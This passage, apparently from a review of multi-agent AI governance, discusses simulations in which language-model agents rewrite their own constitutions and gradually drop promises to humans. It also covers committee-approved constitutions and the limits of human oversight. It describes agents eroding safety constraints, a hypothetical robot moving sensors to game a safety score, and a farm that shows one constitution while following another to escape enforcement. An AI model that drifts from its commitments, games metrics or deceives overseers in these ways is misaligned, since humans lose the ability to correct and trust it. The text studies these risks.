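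Chassang compared four starting constitutions. Altruists promise to send at least 50% of their beer to humans. Enforcers make the same promise and refuse to trade with farms that don't promise at least 40%. Norm enforcers also refuse farms that are not equally selective about their own partners.

Pragmatic norm enforcers send 50% if their partner promises to share and 30% otherwise. They apply all their trading restrictions only if farms sent more than 40% of their beer to humans in the previous round. If the figure was lower, they ask only that a partner send something. These are the averages from ten runs of each:

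| Starting constitution | Beer produced | Beer sent to humans | Share sent | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Enforcer | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

In rounds 80 to 100, farms that started with any of the first three constitutions sent only about 6% of their beer to humans. Many constitutions still mentioned humans, but the promises had become weaker or conditional, or notes about growth and seeds had replaced them. The share also fell among pragmatic norm enforcers, but it was always higher than among the other two kinds of enforcer.

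Refusing to trade protected the promise and reduced production. Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share of their beer than ordinary enforcers did, but they produced 17% less, so humans got almost the same amount. The four constitutions ranked in the same order in ten runs with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with shares of 17%, 25%, 27% and 34%.

Competition was one force that worked against the promise, because a farm that keeps all its beer can invest twice as much as one that sends half away. If both farms produce the same amount and nearly all other farms share half, a constitution that lets a farm keep everything spreads by about 40% per round.

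The other was the random rewriting. If the program picks one of ten slots, the promise has a 2.5% chance of being rewritten each round. Within 28 rounds, about half the constitutions would lose the promise at least once, even if sharing had no disadvantage. Chassang set high rates of rewriting and replacement to make the simulation cheaper, so the experiment is weak evidence of how fast such drift would happen in a real system.

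A simplified model explains why norm enforcement eventually fails. In it, norm enforcers trade only with each other and give away half their beer. When a third of the farms are selfish, an enforcer finds a willing partner two thirds of the time and keeps half the beer, while a selfish farm finds one a third of the time and keeps all of it, so both can invest the same amount. If more farms are selfish, enforcers can invest less than selfish farms and their share of the population falls. Repeated mutations will sooner or later push the population past that point.

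Pragmatic norm enforcers avoid this trap by sharing less and trading more freely when they are losing ground. Chassang proves that, with suitable thresholds and very rare mutations, a population of pragmatic and selfish farms is entirely pragmatic at least half the time. But the proof assumes that selfish farms turn pragmatic as often as pragmatic farms turn selfish. Chassang considers this optimistic because there are more ways to weaken a promise than to rediscover it.

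All the forms of enforcement depend on farms seeing the constitution a partner actually follows, so a farm that could display one constitution and follow another would escape enforcement.

### Where the regress could stop

None of the four constitutions protected the promise from revision. One way to stop the regress is to prevent the agents from changing some rules. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that can rewrite its own code and prompts but cannot delete or demote the five core principles of its constitution. The agent's operator can always shut it down, restore an earlier version or replace it.

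A rule can lose its force without anyone deleting it. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) reports that in an online community of agents, newer text gradually outweighed the original safety constraints. Gafni similarly warns that, with voting rules, control over budgets, appointments and emergencies can leave a higher-level rule with no practical effect. If the hospital barred the robots from changing the safety formula but let them place the sensors, they could raise the score by moving the sensors away from the busiest doorway.

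Fixed rules also preserve mistakes, as when the evolved constitution made players contribute to a pool that destroyed value. *Governance by Design* (2026) proposes "value anchors" that an agent society's constitution must serve, and an institution that monitors drift and can revise the values. The society can then correct a mistake, but someone has to judge the revision, which leads to the same regress as before.

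People could also approve changes at regular intervals. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process for the constitution of a national language model, using Denmark as an example. Citizens suggest and contest provisions, and a committee decides. Commitments based on human rights stay relatively fixed, while the rest remains open to revision.

The simulation had 1,000 citizens, who together made 20 proposals per round and also contested existing provisions. The committee of 25 developers and 25 randomly chosen citizens could handle 20 items per round. Even when every citizen was honest, about 465 items were still waiting after 100 rounds, and 23% of the harmless proposals had not entered the constitution. New proposals alone filled the committee's capacity, so every complaint about an existing provision added to the backlog.

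The committee was good at keeping out harmful provisions. With up to 55% of citizens trying to insert such provisions, at least 95% of runs ended with a constitution that was at least 90% harmless. This result depends heavily on the assumption that all the developers are honest. Honest members mistakenly support a harmful provision 15% of the time, and malicious members support it 95% of the time. If half the citizens are malicious, a harmful provision gets about 17 or 18 votes on average, and it needs 25 to pass. If half the developers were malicious too, it would get 27 or 28.

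Beltoft and colleagues also found that the process withstood any number of malicious citizens when developers held at least 75% of the seats. They acknowledge that giving developers this many seats would reduce citizens' power. Their simulation gives every provision a hidden label, harmful or harmless, which honest members usually identify correctly. A real committee has no such labels, and its members may disagree about what counts as harm.

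A third option is to keep learning from the people the system affects. Beltoft and colleagues would mark some provisions as contested and record the minority's version beside the majority's. To qualify, a disagreement must persist after informed discussion, be shared by a group rather than held by individuals, and concern values rather than facts. A later review can promote the minority's version, and the next revision starts with a record of what people objected to and why.

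Someone still has to decide whom to ask and what to do with the answers. Beltoft and colleagues concede that citizens' input of this kind is mostly "tokenism", Sherry Arnstein's term for consultation that does not bind those in power. Feedback can also mislead the system. *SEABench* warns that agents may respond to users with changes that are too broad. The robots might, for example, cancel all night deliveries because one patient complained about noise. The norms may also have already changed what people want, as when staff get used to late deliveries.

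Fixed rules make most sense for protecting a few powers that people could not easily regain, such as the hospital's ability to stop the robots. Human approval is practical for value functions, which should change rarely, but a committee that had to approve every speed limit would soon have a backlog. Feedback from patients and staff is the best way to discover that an approved value function leaves something out.

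### Who answers for the values

Montes and colleagues want agents to propose and negotiate norms, but argue that this would not make them moral agents. People decide which values matter and translate each one into a goal that a program can measure, such as a low Gini index for equality. The agents then look for norms that serve the goal. Montes and colleagues accept that the agents build values into the norms, because people have delegated that task to them. But the agents have no concept of equality, so they cannot question whether the Gini index measures it well. Montes and colleagues argue that moral agency requires connecting abstract values to concrete behaviour, and that only humans can do this.

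Montes and colleagues also consider agents that start with random goals and reproduce if they succeed. No designer would have chosen the goals that survived, but the researchers argue that a human would still have defined success, and that only humans could interpret a surviving goal as expressing a value.

The argument becomes weaker if agents can change what a value means, because Montes and colleagues rely on humans having "complete control over the meaning of values". Language models can also make the kind of connection that the argument reserves for people. For example, one group in Niranjani and colleagues' public goods game suggested using the Gini index to decide when to pay its poorest members.

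This does not show that the agents are moral agents. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) describes artificial moral agents as systems that follow the same moral standards as people and share human values rather than merely acting in line with them. Rehm's agents do not seem to have stable standards of their own, since whether they accepted their own expulsion depended heavily on a note in the prompt. *Acceptable Misalignment* adds that even moral agents might not have the same values as humans. Moral agency would therefore not make it safe to let agents revise value functions unsupervised.

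Ajmeri and colleagues hold the person or organisation behind an agent accountable for what it does, and argue that this accountability grows with the agent's autonomy. On this view, people remain responsible even after agents start changing the meanings of values, because people set up the process and keep it running. For example, Chassang's farms cut the humans' share to 6% without being told to, but someone had decided to reward expansion and let the farms edit their promises.

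People can answer for such changes only if they can see and reverse them. The hospital would need to record every change to a value function and the reason for it, and have a way to restore the old version. Montes and colleagues prefer that only designers define what values mean. They accept that agents could perhaps learn these definitions, but expect people to keep much more control if agents do not.

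### The case for more autonomy

Human control also has drawbacks, including delay. If each of 20 robots raised one problem a day, a committee that met once a month would face about 600 problems at each meeting. Montes and colleagues expect that agents that adapt their own norms will spare people lengthy discussions and redesigns whenever ethical requirements change. Avoiding a discussion helps when it would be about the details of a speed limit, but helps less when people would use it to work out what they mean by safety. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls instead for democratic regulation that can keep up with AI, which would speed up human decisions rather than reduce their number.

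Scale is another argument for autonomy. Chassang points out that a central monitor cannot observe every interaction in a large population of agents, and suggests training agents to recognise problematic behaviour in others, preserve the evidence and report it. This gives agents more responsibility for monitoring, but people can still decide what to do about the reports.

Agents may also know more about local conditions. Montes and colleagues cite Ostrom's work on self-governing communities in support of letting agents organise themselves. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026) claims that Pitt and colleagues' formal version of her principles established that self-organising institutions can govern shared resources sustainably. That is a strong claim to base on a formalisation, because the people in Ostrom's communities depended on the resource,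 and software agents may not.

Niranjani and colleagues' public goods game provides more direct evidence. When contributing began to destroy value, groups that could amend their own rules did better than groups under the fixed evolved constitution. The agents could see the new multiplier, but nobody had updated the evolved rules to reflect it. A designer who noticed the change could have rerun the search, so local knowledge helps most when conditions change often or when nobody outside is watching.

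This is a better argument for letting agents revise their norms than their value functions. The robots may be the first to discover that a speed limit serves no purpose at three in the morning, but they have no similar advantage in judging how much a patient's sleep matters. The hospital can find that out by asking the patients.
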